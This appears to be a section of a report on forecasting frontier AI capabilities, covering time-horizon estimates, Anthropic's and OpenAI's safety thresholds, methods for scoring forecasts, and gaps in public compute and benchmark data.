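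The simulated evaluators were trying to detect when the horizon crossed 2²⁰ seconds, or about 290 hours of human work. Some estimated the horizon by fitting a logistic curve. Others used a weighted score that gave more credit for harder tasks, which is closer to how companies usually report benchmarks. Evaluators using the logistic method detected the crossing on time even after large budget cuts, but those using the weighted score detected it late, and sometimes not at all, because a high score is impossible on a test without hard tasks.

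This is a good reason to prefer a fitted horizon to an average score, but the comparison is biased towards the horizon because the simulated models succeed and fail according to the same kind of logistic curve that the estimate assumes. Real models may not follow such a curve. A fitted curve also can't replace hard tasks altogether, as AISI found with Mythos Preview.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI use forecasts

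Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and a forecast alone can trigger it. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company considers the threshold met if, among other conditions, it "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If a normal year multiplies effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

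On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the filing does not specify the models, the expected acceleration or a date. Acting on expectations makes sense for a warning, since Anthropic admits in the same filing that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. But without the missing details, outsiders cannot later check whether the forecast was right.

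The threshold also has no margin below it. In August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. METR's interval for the acceleration is so wide that measurement error would largely determine whether a threshold of exactly 2 counts as crossed.

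Anthropic used to have a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but dropped it in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support an exact figure. A sixfold buffer would also have been thin, because testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as Anthropic's 2024 policy specified, leaves only a factor of 1.5 for surprises and for building safeguards.

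The current policy requires a risk report every three to six months but doesn't require capability forecasts. It also states that the company can't yet say in detail which tests it will use to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* apply to models that have reached a capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The company's 2023 draft was more ambitious about prediction. It lists forecasting among its aims, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

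A case from 2026 shows how short a warning can be. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that the company had found preliminary evidence in the preceding weeks that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. A company in that position has weeks to prepare unless it started before the evidence appeared.

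OpenAI has since tightened its requirements. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misbehaviour. This documentation would be a natural place to forecast what the next stage of training will produce.

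Neither company appears to publish capability forecasts with a named test, a date and a probability. Zinner reports that METR listed predictions for future models among the material it could not describe publicly, so Anthropic does make forecasts of some kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

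### How to check a forecast

A forecaster can do five things to make a forecast possible to check:

1. Register it before anyone tests the model. The Halden Freight statement already fixes the date, the budget and the number of successes. It should also explain how to score the forecast if the range turns out to be faulty, as Zero Energy did.
2. Backtest the method on models that are both later and larger than those used for the fit. The gap should be at least as long as the warning needs to be. If safeguards take six months, a backtest that predicts only two months ahead is too easy.
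3. Compare the method with a simple trend, such as a straight line through past scores.
4. Report whether errors tend to be early or late, as well as how large they are.
5. Keep the test version, the scaffold and the token budget the same from the forecast to the result.

For the comparison with a simple trend, the forecaster can calculate

skill = 1 − (average error of the method / average error of the trend)

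A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means the method did no better than the trend, and a negative value means it did worse. The same formula works for other reference methods. Li and Liu's forecasts of a Marin model's loss had a skill of 0.62 relative to Marin's own scaling law, while their version that used only smaller models had a skill of −0.36.

The four dates calculated earlier for the first completion of The Last Ones were all too late, by an average of 9 months. If a method is consistently late, forecasters can correct it by moving its dates earlier. They couldn't do this if half the dates were 9 months early and half were 9 months late, even though the average size of the error would be the same. But forecasters need independent forecasts to establish a consistent bias, and these four dates all started from the same horizon estimate for one model.

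The forecaster gave the Halden Freight statement a probability of 40%, and one outcome can't show whether that was a good estimate. Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% would get 0.25 either way. If events that a forecaster puts at 40% happen 60% of the time, it takes about 24 independent forecasts for the gap to reach two standard errors. A forecaster could collect forecasts faster by making separate predictions for many ranges and models, but these would not be fully independent, because a general jump in ability would affect them all.

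A good forecast can look wrong if the test changes. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared METR's horizon estimates for seven systems on its old and new sets of tasks. One doubling on the old tasks corresponded to an estimated 1.206 doublings on the new ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Dividing METR's old doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to METR's figures of 131 and 89 days for the new tasks. The change of scale therefore accounts for nearly all of the apparent acceleration. Scoring a forecast made on the old tasks against results from the new ones would wrongly suggest that progress had sped up.

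When a test has to change, evaluators should run the same models on both versions, and more of them than they usually do. Costa calculates that it would take roughly 23 to 31 systems to detect a 10% difference in scale reliably, but the two comparisons in the paper had seven and six.

### Why outsiders can rarely run the check

An outsider who wants to backtest a forecast of time horizons from training compute needs both figures for many models. Costa searched public records up to 12 August 2026 and found both for only 7 of 62 selected systems.

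| Type of model | Compute estimate only | METR horizon only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight (35 systems) | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed (27 systems) | 1 | 19 | 7 |

The missing values follow a pattern that makes them hard to fill in statistically. Every open-weight model in the sample had a compute estimate but no horizon, while most closed models had a horizon but no compute estimate. No closed model from 2026 had a compute estimate. The seven models with complete data come from a narrow period, and holding back the latest two for a backtest would leave only five to fit.

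A single author did the audit, chose systems partly because an earlier attempt at a forecast needed them, and describes it as "not a census". The figure of 7 in 62 therefore doesn't apply to all AI models. Still, a forecaster can't fill the gaps by adding more models of the same kinds, because the missing figures depend on what companies disclose and which models METR tests.

Many scores can also come from very few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon project. Costa calculates that this is equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. An error in METR's tasks or methods could affect all 52 results, so they are not 52 independent checks on a trend.

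Companies have disclosed more since the audit, but not the missing figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, but oaoage notes that outsiders can compare only the slopes because each company measures loss differently. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an Anthropic co-founder said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each. This upper limit is not enough to place a model on a scaling curve.

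Outsiders can still check forecasts based on release dates, but a company can have a model internally long before releasing it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's curve includes internal models from August, September and November 2026, none of which the company had released by early December. A forecast could match the release date exactly and still be at least three months late for anyone worried about theft or misuse inside the company.

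Sealed forecasts would let companies keep the details from competitors. Before training a model, a company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast, a short code that would reveal any later change to the text, and then publish the forecast itself when it released the model. It could also give a copy to independent evaluators, whom Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to embed in the company, so that they could score the forecast even if the company never released the model.
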